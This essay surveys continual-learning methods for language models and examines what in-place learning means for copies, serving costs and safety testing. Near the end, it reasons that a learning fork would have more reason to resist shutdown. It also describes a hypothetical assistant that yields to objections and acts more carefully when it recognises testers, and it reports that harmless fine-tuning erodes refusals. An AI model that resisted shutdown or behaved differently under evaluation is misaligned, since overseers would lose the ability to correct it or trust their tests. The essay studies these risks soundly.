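2. The software averages the gradients of the prediction errors and takes one training step.
3. The model reads the next 1,000 tokens with the changed weights, and the cycle repeats.

A document of 128,000 tokens therefore changes the weights 128 times. The changes affect only the last quarter of the network's feedforward layers, the type of layer that holds much of the model's stored knowledge. The researchers added a second, fixed feedforward layer next to each of these to protect what the model learned in its original training. In a version with 760 million weights, 88 million (about 12%) can change.

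A model trained in the ordinary way is a poor starting point for this. Suppose a model has a single weight, *w*. For half of all documents its error is (*w* − 1)², and for the other half it is 4(*w* − 3)². The best frozen weight is 2.6, which gives an average error of 1.6. Now let the model take one training step on each document, with a learning rate of 0.1, before measuring the error:

| Starting weight | Average error if frozen | Average error after one step |
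|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| 1.4 | 5.2 | 0.26 |

A starting weight of 1.4 is better because documents of the second kind have a steep gradient, so a single step moves the weight from 1.4 to 2.68. The starting weight can therefore be set to suit documents of the first kind, which correct it more slowly.

Tandon and colleagues therefore train the starting weights to give a low error after the updates. This outer training loop has to calculate how a change in the starting weights would alter every later step. In a small experiment without attention, updates from an ordinary starting point hardly helped, while updates from a specially trained one did almost as well as full attention. Judging by the table, testing such a model with its starting weights frozen could be misleading, so a useful test has to let the weights change as they would in use.

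The largest model had 3 billion weights and learned from 164 billion tokens. It predicted the text of books slightly better than a full-attention model of the same size at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and it read the longest inputs 2.7 times as fast. Two other fast designs, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, did worse relative to full attention as the text got longer.

The updates preserve the general content of a document much better than its details. In one standard test, the model must find a pass key hidden in a long text. At 128,000 tokens, a model with full attention found it 99% of the time, and the self-updating model found it 6% of the time. When the hidden item was a long random identifier, the rates were 64% and 3%. A coding agent that learned a project through such updates might know its general style but get a function's name wrong.

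The model also trains on its own output, taking a training step after every 1,000 tokens it writes. It then uses the updated weights without any test. Tandon and colleagues read about 20 samples of the resulting text and found them reasonable.

These changes disappear when the document ends, so *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) classifies test-time training as a form of learning from the input. Two instances that start from the same checkpoint and read the same book should end up with practically the same weights. Instances that read different texts differ only as two ordinary chatbots do when they have different conversations in their input.

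Resetting is optional, however. It suits unrelated puzzles, but much of a robot's or an assistant's experience is connected. Tandon and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a robot arm learning from its own video stream improved much more without the reset.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own training examples

Zweiger and colleagues at MIT designed SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs) to make lasting changes to a model's weights. They compare it to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. Training a model directly on a passage teaches it little, so SEAL first has the model write a list of the passage's implications, which the researchers call a self-edit.

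The inner loop turns a passage into a change in the weights:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a self-edit.
2. The software trains an adapter on it.
3. The changed model answers questions about the passage without having the passage in its input.

The outer loop trains the model to write more useful self-edits:

1. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages.
2. The software runs the inner loop three times on each self-edit and averages the scores.
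3. It keeps the best self-edit for each passage.
4. It trains the model on those 50 examples, then starts again with new passages.

One round takes 750 small training runs (50 × 5 × 3), or about six hours on two high-end GPUs. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. They then trained it on 200 new passages, either one at a time or all together, and tested it on 974 questions about them.

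| Training text | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's self-edits, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and text by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The outer loop clearly helped, raising the score on single passages from 39.7% to 47.0%. SEAL also beat text from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, by 0.7 percentage points there. That lead is less certain, because with 974 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by 1.6 points.

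Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could understand fully when they were in its input. The model would therefore probably score well above 47% if each passage were saved as a note and copied back into the input. Their method is more useful when there is too much text to fit in the input, such as a large archive.

SEAL was also applied to the eight ARC puzzles, where a self-edit specifies which variants of the puzzle to produce and how long and how strongly to train on them. After the outer loop, 72.5% of the self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20%.

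To measure forgetting, the researchers gave the model eight passages in sequence, updating its weights after each one and retesting it on all the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually with each update but did not collapse. SEAL has no special protection against forgetting, so this result shows how much the model forgets without a remedy. But eight passages is a very short history, since an assistant that learned from every document it handled could get through that many in a morning.

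The single-passage scores do not show whether a model can safely accumulate updates, because each update started from the same model. The 200-passage experiment combined all the material in one training run, which is closer to central retraining.

SEAL tests the changed model during the outer loop, but only to decide which self-edits to imitate. A developer could also use this test to screen updates before release, rejecting any that lowered the score on old and new questions. But every new passage would then need questions with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions while it still has the passage in its input. If the model misread the passage, however, the same mistake could appear in both the training text and the test.

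A reviewer could also read the self-edits, which are plain text in the passage experiments, and catch a false statement before it entered the weights. Reading them would not reveal what the training might do to the rest of the model's knowledge. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up with the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B, defines a self-edit more broadly as any executable procedure by which a system changes itself. In principle, that includes code that collects new data or rewrites the software around the model, and such code would be much harder to review. But the study, like SEAL, limits self-edits to training data and training settings.

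### Learning from the user's next message

SEAL learns from documents. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, train an assistant on its user's replies instead. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that carries out tasks on a personal computer. In this version, it sends its requests to a model on a server, and the model keeps training while people use it:

1. The model answers a request or runs a program.
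2. A judge, which is another language model, reads the user's next message or the program's result. It scores the answer +1, −1 or 0.
3. If the message contains a useful correction, the judge turns it into a short hint.
4. After 16 scored answers, the software trains the model and sends the new weights to the server.

A score applies to a whole answer, while a hint can correct individual words. Suppose the user complains about bold headings, and the judge writes the hint "Use plain prose". The software adds the hint to the original request and has the same model recalculate how likely each token of its answer would have been. Training then moves the model without the hint towards the model with it. Apart from some refinements, the push on a token is

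push = share × [log(probability with the hint) − log(probability without it)]

where the share is the token's part of the probability among the four likeliest tokens. Suppose a bold marker and the word "The" had probabilities of 60% and 30%, with 5% for each of the other two candidates. If the hint reverses the first two figures, the push is 0.6 × (−0.69) = −0.42 on the bold marker and 0.3 × 0.69 = +0.21 on "The". The software limits the part in square brackets to between −1 and +1, so that one odd hint can't cause a violent change.

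The experiment had three users, all simulated by a language model. A student wanted homework answers without signs of AI writing, such as bold text and numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, which the researchers defined as at least 100 tokens. A teacher wanted friendly comments with phrases such as "well done!". None of them stated these wishes in their first message. The model that answered them, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, has about 4 billion weights. The researchers counted how many sessions it took until this model's first answer satisfied the user three times in a row.

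| Method | Sessions needed, one system for all three users | Sessions needed, a separate system for each |
|---|---|---|
| Training on scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Training on scores alone | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Training on hints alone | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory tool | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, another memory tool | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their method learns more efficiently than the memory tools, but this is true only when the three users share a model. With a separate model for each user, training the weights was no faster on average than taking notes. For the student it was slower, taking 19.2 sessions to Mem0's 13.4. The benefit came from pooling, as Drexler would have predicted. These users were easy to pool, however, because the model could tell from each request whether to do homework, grade it or comment on it. Two students who wanted opposite formatting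 would have been a harder test.

Training also took far more computing than keeping notes. The system used eight GPUs for this small model: four for training, two for answering users and two for judging. Wang and colleagues point out in its favour that changed weights, unlike notes, do not lengthen the input of every later request. A larger model with 32 billion weights did not learn faster and needed 12.5 sessions with shared training.

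The changes persist from one session to the next, and users get the new weights without any test of how the model now behaves. The judge filters only the training data. Its instructions cover whether the answer met the user's wishes but not whether those wishes were acceptable. A user who wanted to pass off AI work as their own could therefore train the model to help.

The simulated student is weaker evidence of this than it first appears. The main text describes a student who tries to hide the use of AI, but the instructions in the appendix tell the simulated student to ask for explanations and forbid any request to hide the help. The examples show the model replacing bold text with ordinary sentences, which an honest student might also prefer.

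Wang and colleagues name two unsolved problems for real-world use. Misleading or malicious corrections could poison the model, so the training data would need stronger filters. A personal model may also store private information in its weights, which would make it attractive to attackers.

### Nested Learning: parts that change at different speeds

In all these designs, a change either soon disappears or may overwrite older knowledge. Google's Nested Learning is meant to avoid this trade-off by updating different parts of a model at different speeds. An earlier Google design, Titans, combined a frozen main model with a small memory module that changed its own weights whenever something surprising happened, according to Transformer.

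According to Behrouz and colleagues, attention in a standard language model takes in each new token at once, while the feedforward layers never change after training. The researchers compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. To address it, they add feedforward blocks that update at rates between the two extremes.

Each block has its own interval, measured in tokens. At the end of each interval, the software adds up the corrections from the tokens in it and changes that block's weights. For example, if four blocks had intervals of 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, a text of 64,000 tokens would change their weights 64, 16, 4 and 1 times, respectively. Blocks that change more often adapt faster but also forget faster.

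If a fast block loses something important, a slower block may still hold it. The slower blocks also shape the starting weights of the faster ones, so the lost knowledge can return to the fast block. Behrouz and colleagues argue that this makes important knowledge hard to forget, but their argument depends on the knowledge having reached a slower block.

How long a change lasts depends on both the version and the block. In one version, each fast block returns to a learned starting point at the end of its stretch of text, and only the slower level keeps lasting changes. Other versions connect the blocks differently. Developers can also use the feedforward weights of an existing model as the starting weights of the new blocks.

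The prototype, Hope, combines these blocks with a component that learns its own update rule. Google tested it on tasks such as learning a new language, answering questions about new documents and finding information in long texts. The site Transformer reports that Hope has 760 million to 1.3 billion weights and beat standard models on several benchmarks. The tests did not show whether Hope could acquire new skills in real-world settings. Chris Paxton, a robotics researcher, told the site that Hope seemed "far from use on anything more than toy tasks".

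Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the design was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, doubted that his results were enough to achieve continual learning.

Behrouz and colleagues argue that the design can be fast because, at any moment, it updates only the blocks that have reached the end of their interval. They are less confident about a training method they built on the same principle, which may require too much computation for larger networks.

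The updates happen on a schedule, and the model uses them without any prior test. Liu warns that several learning systems in one model can become very hard to control, because nobody may know which of them caused a mistake. But the different update speeds might make checking easier. A developer could test each change to the slowest block before using it and reset the fast blocks regularly, so only short-lived changes would escape review. Behrouz and colleagues do not propose such a test.

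The brain stores memories in two stages. The paper compares its design to the first, which happens while a person is awake. Google's later "sleep" phase resembles the second, in which the brain replays recent experience and moves it into long-term storage.

### Demonstrations and products

These experiments are some distance from a product. The models that Tandon and colleagues trained had not yet learned to follow instructions, and SEAL used a public set of passages with ready-made questions. OpenClaw-RL comes closest to ordinary use. OpenClaw is a working assistant, and the training code is public, so anyone with a suitable open model and enough GPUs could train their own assistant this way. But the published results on personal assistants come from simulated users.

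As far as public evidence shows, no leading laboratory yet sells a general-purpose model that learns in any of these ways. Transformer reports that Google lets business customers adjust Gemini with adapters through its Vertex AI platform. This gives customers different weights, but the changes come from a training job the customers start, not from the model's own work. Lyft's matching software learns continuously in commercial use, but it is far simpler than a language model.

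### Obstacles that remain

Catastrophic forgetting and poor recall of details are the best-measured obstacles. Instability is another obstacle, and all three groups that trained language models on new inputs or replies had to work around it. Tandon and colleagues froze the attention layers because changing them during use made the outer training loop unstable. They also found that steps based on fewer than 1,000 tokens were too unstable and used the hardware inefficiently. Zweiger and colleagues found two common reinforcement learning methods unstable and used a simpler one instead. With the 32-billion-weight model, the number of sessions rose from 12.5 to 16.1 when Wang and colleagues chose hints at random instead of by their selection rule.

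Limiting the size of each push also mattered. In a separate test on mathematical problems with software tools, the model's answers kept getting longer. By the end, half of them hit the length limit without the restriction, compared with a fifth with it. A developer watching a central training run can stop it when this happens, but an assistant that trains itself on someone's laptop or server would need an automatic way to detect the problem.

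Each design is slow at a different stage. The document-reading model is fast in use, but it took 3.4 times as long to train as a full-attention model on texts of 8,000 tokens, and developers usually spend most of their training effort on short texts. Tandon and colleagues think better software could close much of the gap, or that developers could add the method late in training. SEAL needs 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate a single self-edit because it must train and test a model each time, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning can often score an answer with a simple comparison.

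The models also need people to give them something reliable to learn from. SEAL needs questions with known answers, and OpenClaw-RL needs users to complain when something is wrong and to do so honestly. Liu told Transformer that existing methods, including Nested Learning, still rely on people to feed the model neatly packaged data. In his view, a system that learned as people do would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

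Nobody has shown that the results hold for the largest models. The main language models in the experiments had between 1 billion and 32 billion weights, while Cursor's Composer 2 started from a model with about a trillion. The best evidence on how the results change with size comes from Tandon and colleagues. Their method's advantage over full attention shrank as models grew to about 760 million weights, then stayed roughly level up to 3 billion. They expect the advantage to hold in much larger training runs, but applying that to a trillion-weight model means extrapolating by a factor of several hundred.

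The difficulty of checking each change is the obstacle that more computing power is least likely to remove. A model that updates itself 128 times while reading one document leaves no time for a review after each update. Yejin Choi, a co-author of that work, warned at Davos that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for models that keep learning. A developer could instead test the learning procedure by letting the model read thousands of varied documents and examining how it behaves after each one. This is a reasonable test for a model that resets, because it starts every document with the same weights. If the changes persist, the order of the documents also matters, because each order could leave the model with different weights, and even ten documents can be read in more than 3.6 million orders.

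## What happens to interchangeable copies when each one learns

Suppose a developer rents out 1,000 instances of a trillion-weight model for six months, each to a different firm. One firm is an insurer and another is a shipping company. On the first day every instance has the same weights, so any of them could do any firm's work. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan raises a similar case, in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model that learns about the business and updates every minute.

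Under central retraining, the developer pools the firms' interaction data and releases a new checkpoint each month, so all the instances change together six times. Under in-place learning, each instance trains on its own firm's work, and by the end there are 1,000 different versions of the model.

### Lost, replaced, rolled back and faulty instances

| Event | Central retraining | In-place learning |
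|---|---|---|
| A server failure destroys the insurer's instance | The developer loads the current checkpoint onto another server | The developer loads the fork's last backup, without anything the fork learned since |
| The insurer needs a replacement at once | Any of the other 999 instances will do | Only a copy of the insurer's own fork will do |
| A recent change has made the answers worse | One rollback fixes all 1,000 instances | Each affected fork returns to its own earlier checkpoint |
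| Staff find a fault in one instance | The other 999 have it too | The others may or may not have it |

Under in-place learning, a failure erases whatever the insurer's copy has learned since its last backup. That is at most a day of learning if the copy is backed up every night, but without backups the insurer has to return to the model it rented six months ago.

A rollback is harder to plan when each copy learns separately. Suppose the insurer's fork starts rejecting a certain kind of valid claim in week 8, and nobody notices until week 26. If the developer kept weekly backups, engineers can find the change in about five tests by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining range. But restoring the week 7 version discards 19 weeks of learning, most of it probably useful. Under central retraining, every firm loses the latest month's improvements in a rollback, even firms that never handle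 insurance claims.

Copies also become harder to repair and upgrade once each one learns separately. If a fault was already in the original checkpoint, most copies probably still have it, and the developer has to repair each set of weights separately. If the developer later releases a better general model, a firm must choose between the new model and what its own copy has learned, unless someone finds a way to merge them.

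In a later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compares switching away from such a model to firing an employee who has months of knowledge about the organization. He points out that he can now start a software project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. He expects in-place learning to end that freedom and let developers charge more.

### Copying and substitution

A fork is still a file, so if the insurer opens a second office, the developer can give it an exact copy of the insurer's fork. Sending a terabyte over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 13 minutes. But the firms can no longer use an existing instance from one firm in place of another's. The shipping company's instance has never learned the insurer's rules for claims, and its weights may contain the shipping company's confidential information.

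Exact copies also drift apart if they both keep learning. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues repeatedly trained a small image-recognition network from the same starting weights, on the same pictures in the same order. On ordinary processors, every run gave identical weights. On GPUs, whose calculations vary slightly from run to run, the weights diverged within 100 training steps, and the finished networks disagreed on 3.7% of test pictures. The insurer's two offices could therefore end up with different models even if both copies did exactly the same work. To prevent this, the developer could let one copy learn and regularly overwrite the other with it.

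Instances with frozen weights also differ when they have different notes, but the shipping company's instance can still replace the insurer's once the developer gives it the insurer's notes.

How interchangeable forks remain depends on the task. The insurer's fork and the shipping company's fork may still write equally good thank-you letters but apply different definitions of storm damage.

### Measuring disagreement

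Engineers call the share of cases on which two models give different answers predictive churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines it as

churn(A, B) = number of test cases on which A and B differ ÷ number of test cases

Two models' accuracies are a poor guide to the churn between them. The same work gives the example of model A, with 90% accuracy, and model B, with 91%. If B gets everything right that A does, plus another 1%, churn can be as low as 1%. If the two models are never wrong on the same input, churn is 10% + 9% = 19%. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that churn cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates.

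*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) explains that churn can disrupt systems a company built around the first model, even when accuracy stays the same. The insurer's accounting software, for example, might rely on the model always putting hail damage in the same category.

The experiment most like the 1,000 firms is in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). The researchers trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 started from the same pretrained weights, apart from a small new output layer, and were trained on the same examples in different orders. Each copy scored about 84%, and two copies agreed on 93.1% of examples on average, so churn was 6.9%. Yet all 100 were right on only 66% of the examples, so a correct answer from one copy did not guarantee a correct answer from the others.

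Two later studies give a wider range. Zhou, Savova and Wang trained a related model, RoBERTa-large, five times on each of 13 tasks, changing only the random choices in training (*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, 2025). *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compares models that started from the same pretrained weights with models that were pretrained separately, using test sentences that reveal when a model relies on shortcuts.

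| Source | Task | Churn, same start | Churn, different starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Film reviews: positive or negative | 1.9% | |
| *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* | Whether one sentence follows from another | 6.9% | |
| Zhou and colleagues | Choosing the likelier cause or effect | 32.4% | |
| *The MultiBERTs* | Shortcut test, all sentences | 7.8% | 11.9% |
| *The MultiBERTs* | Shortcut test, sentences where the shortcut fails | 11.7% | 18.1% |
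| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | Sorting small photographs into ten classes | 5.7% | 8.0% |

The 32.4% probably overstates the problem. Accuracy on that task varied widely between the five runs, with a standard deviation of almost 13 percentage points, so some runs may have failed to learn the task at all. A developer would discard a model that failed in this way. The other figures show that a shared starting point reduces churn but doesn't eliminate it, and that models disagree more on unfamiliar material.

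All of these models are tiny compared with a trillion-weight model, and the copies in each comparison trained on the same data. The 1,000 forks train on different work for six months, so they would probably diverge more than copies of the same size trained on one dataset.

Copies trained on the same data can also differ in safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes training a Llama model with about a billion weights on the same ordinary instructions five times, varying only the random choices in training. In the most extreme case, scores on a test of harmful answers ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

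### Central updates change answers too

Central retraining keeps the 1,000 instances interchangeable with one another, but not with last month's version. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights and counted negative flips, questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one got wrong.

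On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, between 25% and 29% of the old version's correct answers became wrong after an update. When Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3, overall accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points, but 277 of 951 correct answers became wrong, so the new version must have correctly answered about 260 questions that the old one got wrong. Some of these changes reflect luck, because the models had to answer without reasoning first and Llama 3 got only about a third of the questions right. On school mathematics, where the models wrote out their reasoning, 8.1% of correct answers became wrong after the Llama update and 2.6% after the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.

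*MUSCLE* (2024) reports more negative flips when an update brings a smaller gain in performance. Frequent retraining brings many small gains, so it could cause more negative flips. But the updates in the paper were whole new releases, such as Llama 2 replacing Llama 1, and a few hours of further training should change a model much less.

Sheng and Lu also tried keeping the old version and sending it the 10% of requests that the new one seemed most likely to get wrong. This clearly improved accuracy in only one of three cases (by 1.8 percentage points), because the old version also gets some of those requests wrong. The insurer could use this method with either design, but it would have to run two models.

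### Storing 1,000 forks

At one byte per weight, the shared checkpoint takes up one terabyte, so the original and six monthly releases take up seven. The 1,000 forks take up 1,000 terabytes, and a weekly backup of each for 26 weeks brings the total to 26,000. The developer could save space by storing only the weights that changed, as Cursor does when it sends out new versions of Composer.

Storage is affordable at this scale, but giving each individual a full set of weights would be impractical. In Chan's other scenario, half of the world's adults, roughly three billion people, have a personal assistant that keeps learning. Storing full weights for all of them would take three billion terabytes. An adapter the size of a phone video would be far more practical.

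### Running 1,000 forks

Forks cost much more to run than to store. A chip has to read a model's weights from memory before it can use them. When many users share the weights, the chip reads them once for everybody. A fork can spread that work only over its own firm's requests.

In an interview with Patel, Reiner Pope, the head of the chip company MatX, went through the calculation behind the essay's estimate of a hundredfold penalty for a single user with personal weights. *Reiner Pope* (2026), a set of study cards on the interview, gives the formulas. Leaving out the memory that each user's conversation needs, they are

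computing time = B × active weights ÷ computing speed

reading time = total weights ÷ memory speed

B is the batch size, the number of texts the model is generating at once. Active weights are the ones that the model uses for a given token, since many large models use only some of their weights each time. The slower of the two processes sets the pace, so the chips work most efficiently when the two times are equal:

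B = (computing speed ÷ memory speed) × (total weights ÷ active weights)

Pope puts the first ratio at about 300 for most GPUs and the second at 8 for DeepSeek V3. Their product is the essay's figure of 2,400.

When a chip serves a single user, it reads only the active weights for each token. Reading them takes about 300 times as long as computing with them, so each token costs about 300 times as much as in a full batch. Patel's figure of "100x+" is therefore conservative.

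Pope's ratio of 8 doesn't fit his other figures. He gets it by assuming that DeepSeek V3 uses 32 of its 256 experts, which are separate blocks of weights. But he also says that 37 billion of the model's 700 billion weights are active, a ratio of about 19, which would raise the efficient batch to about 5,700. The penalty for a single user stays at 300 because it depends only on the hardware.

Long conversations reduce the penalty. If reading a user's conversation from memory takes three times as long as the computing, a token takes three units of time instead of one in a full batch, and 303 instead of 300 for a single user. The penalty then falls from a factor of 300 to about 100.

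A firm can also run many tasks at once on its own fork. With Pope's ratio of 8 and short conversations, the penalty falls as follows:

| Texts generated at once | Cost per token compared with a full batch |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 300 times |
| 24 | about 100 times |
| 240 | 10 times |
| 2,400 | the same |

To reach the last row, a firm would have to generate about 150,000 tokens every second.

The forks also need more chips, even when they are idle. Pope says each Nvidia Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least four chips. Keeping 1,000 forks ready takes 4,000 chips. At Pope's round figure of $2 per chip per hour, that costs about $35 million over six months, or $35,000 per firm. The shared model might need 40 chips, which would leave about 10 gigabytes for each firm's conversations and cost $350 per firm. Firms could save money by unloading their forks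 at night, but training the forks would add to the cost.

Patel's estimate applies only if a firm's knowledge requires changing all the weights. With adapters, all 1,000 firms would share the main weights, and the chips could read them once for everyone.

### When identical instances fail together

The strongest reason to want different instances is that identical ones make the same mistakes. If each instance has a 1% chance of failing on a given problem, the expected number of failures among 1,000 instances is 10 under either design. But if the instances always give the same answer, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. If their failures are independent, between 4 and 16 will usually fail.

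If a new government form confuses ten of 1,000 instances, the firms using those ten can borrow help from the others, but if it confuses all 1,000 at once, no working instance is left. A malicious message that tricks one instance can also trick the rest. In robotics, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that errors from a common checkpoint can help a local failure spread through a fleet of warehouse robots or delivery vehicles.

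Forks give less protection than this calculation suggests, because they inherit many of the same weaknesses. Pairs of the 100 BERT copies gave different answers on only 6.9% of examples. If their errors had been independent, one copy would have been right and the other wrong on about 27%. The gap implies a correlation of at least 0.74 between their errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical.

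For N instances with failure probability p and correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ])

| Correlation | Expected failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 3 |
| 0.74 (as in the BERT experiment) | 10 | 86 |
| 1 (identical) | 10 | 99 |

At a correlation of 0.74, forks would fail together almost as badly as identical instances. The correlation among the 1,000 firms' forks should be lower, since the BERT copies all trained on the same examples. Patel expects learning from different experiences to make AI systems more diverse than today's, which he describes as fewer than five prominent and very similar minds. Even identical instances don't always fail together, because they choose words partly at random and read different notes.

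When all the copies fail together, the fault is also easier to notice and diagnose, as with GPT-4o's flattery. A developer could keep much of that advantage and limit the damage by training five checkpoints and giving each to 200 firms. A fault in one checkpoint would leave 800 instances working, and the developer would have five models to store and test instead of 1,000. In *The MultiBERTs*, models with different starts disagreed more, which suggests pretraining the five separately, but this would cost far more than training five versions from one start.

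### Whether a particular instance is worth preserving

Replaceability also affects whether an AI system would have a reason to resist the loss of a particular instance. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a system with goals for the future usually has a reason to continue existing so that it can work towards them. But he added that software able to make exact copies of itself need not care much about any particular copy, as long as its goals survive. Under central retraining, shutting down the insurer's instance would therefore matter little, since another instance with the same notes could carry on. Shutting down a fork without a backup would erase six months of learning and any changes to its goals, so the fork would have more reason to resist. An up-to-date backup would remove most of that reason, but a rollback to an older version would not.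 This assumes the system has lasting goals and makes plans to achieve them, which Bostrom's argument does not establish for any existing model.

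## What a safety test still says after further training

A developer who rents out 1,000 learning copies of a model can test the checkpoint they all start from. The results apply to those weights. After six months of learning, a firm's copy may behave differently, and the developer can't use the old results to tell how much it has changed.

CodeBot, a hypothetical coding assistant from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, passes its tests before release. It refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After it has learned from its users for six months, its test results are out of date, even though nobody has attacked it. It has become better at exploiting vulnerabilities because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. Other users object when it refuses a request, and because most of them have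 an honest purpose, it has learned to give way to anyone who objects. It may also have learned to recognize the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and to be more careful with those than with ordinary requests.

This story is hypothetical, but the models that Williams and colleagues retrained on simulated users' ratings did learn to give harmful encouragement to the users who rewarded it. Government institutes that test models before release would face the same problem, because people would go on to use later versions that the institutes never saw. The Oxford group adds that the model could also learn from constant retesting. A developer can prevent the model from learning directly from a test by testing a copy with learning switched off, but test material can still get into the training data by accident, as happened with Cursor's benchmark.

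### Bounded and legible updates

How quickly a safety test goes out of date depends largely on how bounded and how legible the updates are. Updates are bounded if something limits how far they can move the system from the tested version. Without a limit, enough learning could move it arbitrarily far. Updates are legible if a person can read what the system has learned, which they can't do if the lesson exists only as changed numbers.

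When a system stores what it learns in a notes file with a maximum length, a reviewer can read the file, delete a bad note, or remove the whole file to get the tested system back. At the opposite extreme, an assistant that trains its main weights after every conversation can change without limit, and a reviewer can't read the changes. SEAL, the MIT model that writes its own training text, lies in between, because a reviewer can read the text but not the resulting change in the weights.

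An agent's notes can undermine a safety test even if people can read them. The agent may behave differently after months of taking notes, and testers can't easily reproduce this before release because they would have to invent months of connected experience. If many agents share one store of notes, a bad conclusion written by one can also reach the rest.

A developer who trains a model centrally can choose the training examples, removing those that reward bad behaviour and adding examples of good behaviour. When a model learns on the job, what it learns depends on the work it does. For example, a sales assistant that learns from completed sales may learn to mislead customers.

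### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Researchers know most about the effects of fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) credits Qi and colleagues with showing in 2023 that fine-tuning on even harmless examples can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests.

Alssum and colleagues measured the effect on LLaMA2-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. They first gave it safety training on 10,000 examples, half harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Then they trained an adapter on ordinary material and counted how often the model complied with harmful requests from three public test sets. They repeated this with stored safety examples mixed into the training as a remedy.

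| Training material | Harmful requests fulfilled after ordinary fine-tuning | With replayed safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 school maths problems | 66.0% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 programming tasks | 46.4% | 0.5% |
| 5,000 sentences from film reviews | 6.2% | 0.7% |

Training on the maths problems did ten times as much damage as training on the film reviews, though the problems contained nothing harmful, so a developer can't judge the risk by how harmless the material looks. The absolute figures may be less typical of commercial models, whose safety training may be more robust than the short training used here.

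In 2025, researchers at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, reported a stranger effect called emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, the models gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. A developer who retested only the models' programming would have missed this.

Those experiments used a single round of training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained three models on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. After each dataset, they tested each model with harmful requests. The table gives the share of these requests that the models fulfilled, averaged over the four stages and three repetitions.

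| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Penalty for drifting from the original model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Selection of examples with a moderate effect on the weights | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

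Before this training, Qwen2.5 fulfilled 2.1% of such requests and LLaMA fulfilled 3.2%. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the rates also varied widely around their averages from one stage to the next, with a standard deviation of 13.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5 and 22.5 for LLaMA, so a model could pass a test after training on one dataset and fail it after the next.

None of these experiments tested live in-place learning. The researchers trained on fixed datasets they had chosen, then tested the result. An assistant that learns from its users would have messier data and might take smaller steps, and it isn't obvious whether its refusals would hold up better or worse. Williams and colleagues came closer, but they used simulated users and trained in separate rounds.

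### How many clean answers a test needs

Testing every new version would solve the problem if tests were cheap enough. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that a certain fault occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers. If the fault occurs with probability p, the chance that n answers in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer needs this chance to be at most 5% when p is 1 in 10,000:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

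So if 30,000 answers contain no fault, the developer can make the claim. If one contains a fault, the developer needs about 47,000 answers in total, with no second fault. The next table multiplies 30,000 by the number of versions a developer would have to test in six months.

| Design | Versions | Clean answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| One shared checkpoint a month | 6 | 180,000 |
| One shared checkpoint every five hours | about 870 | 26 million |
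| 1,000 forks, each updated once a day | 182,000 | 5.5 billion |

A model that changes its weights 128 times while reading one long document would need 3.8 million answers for that document alone.

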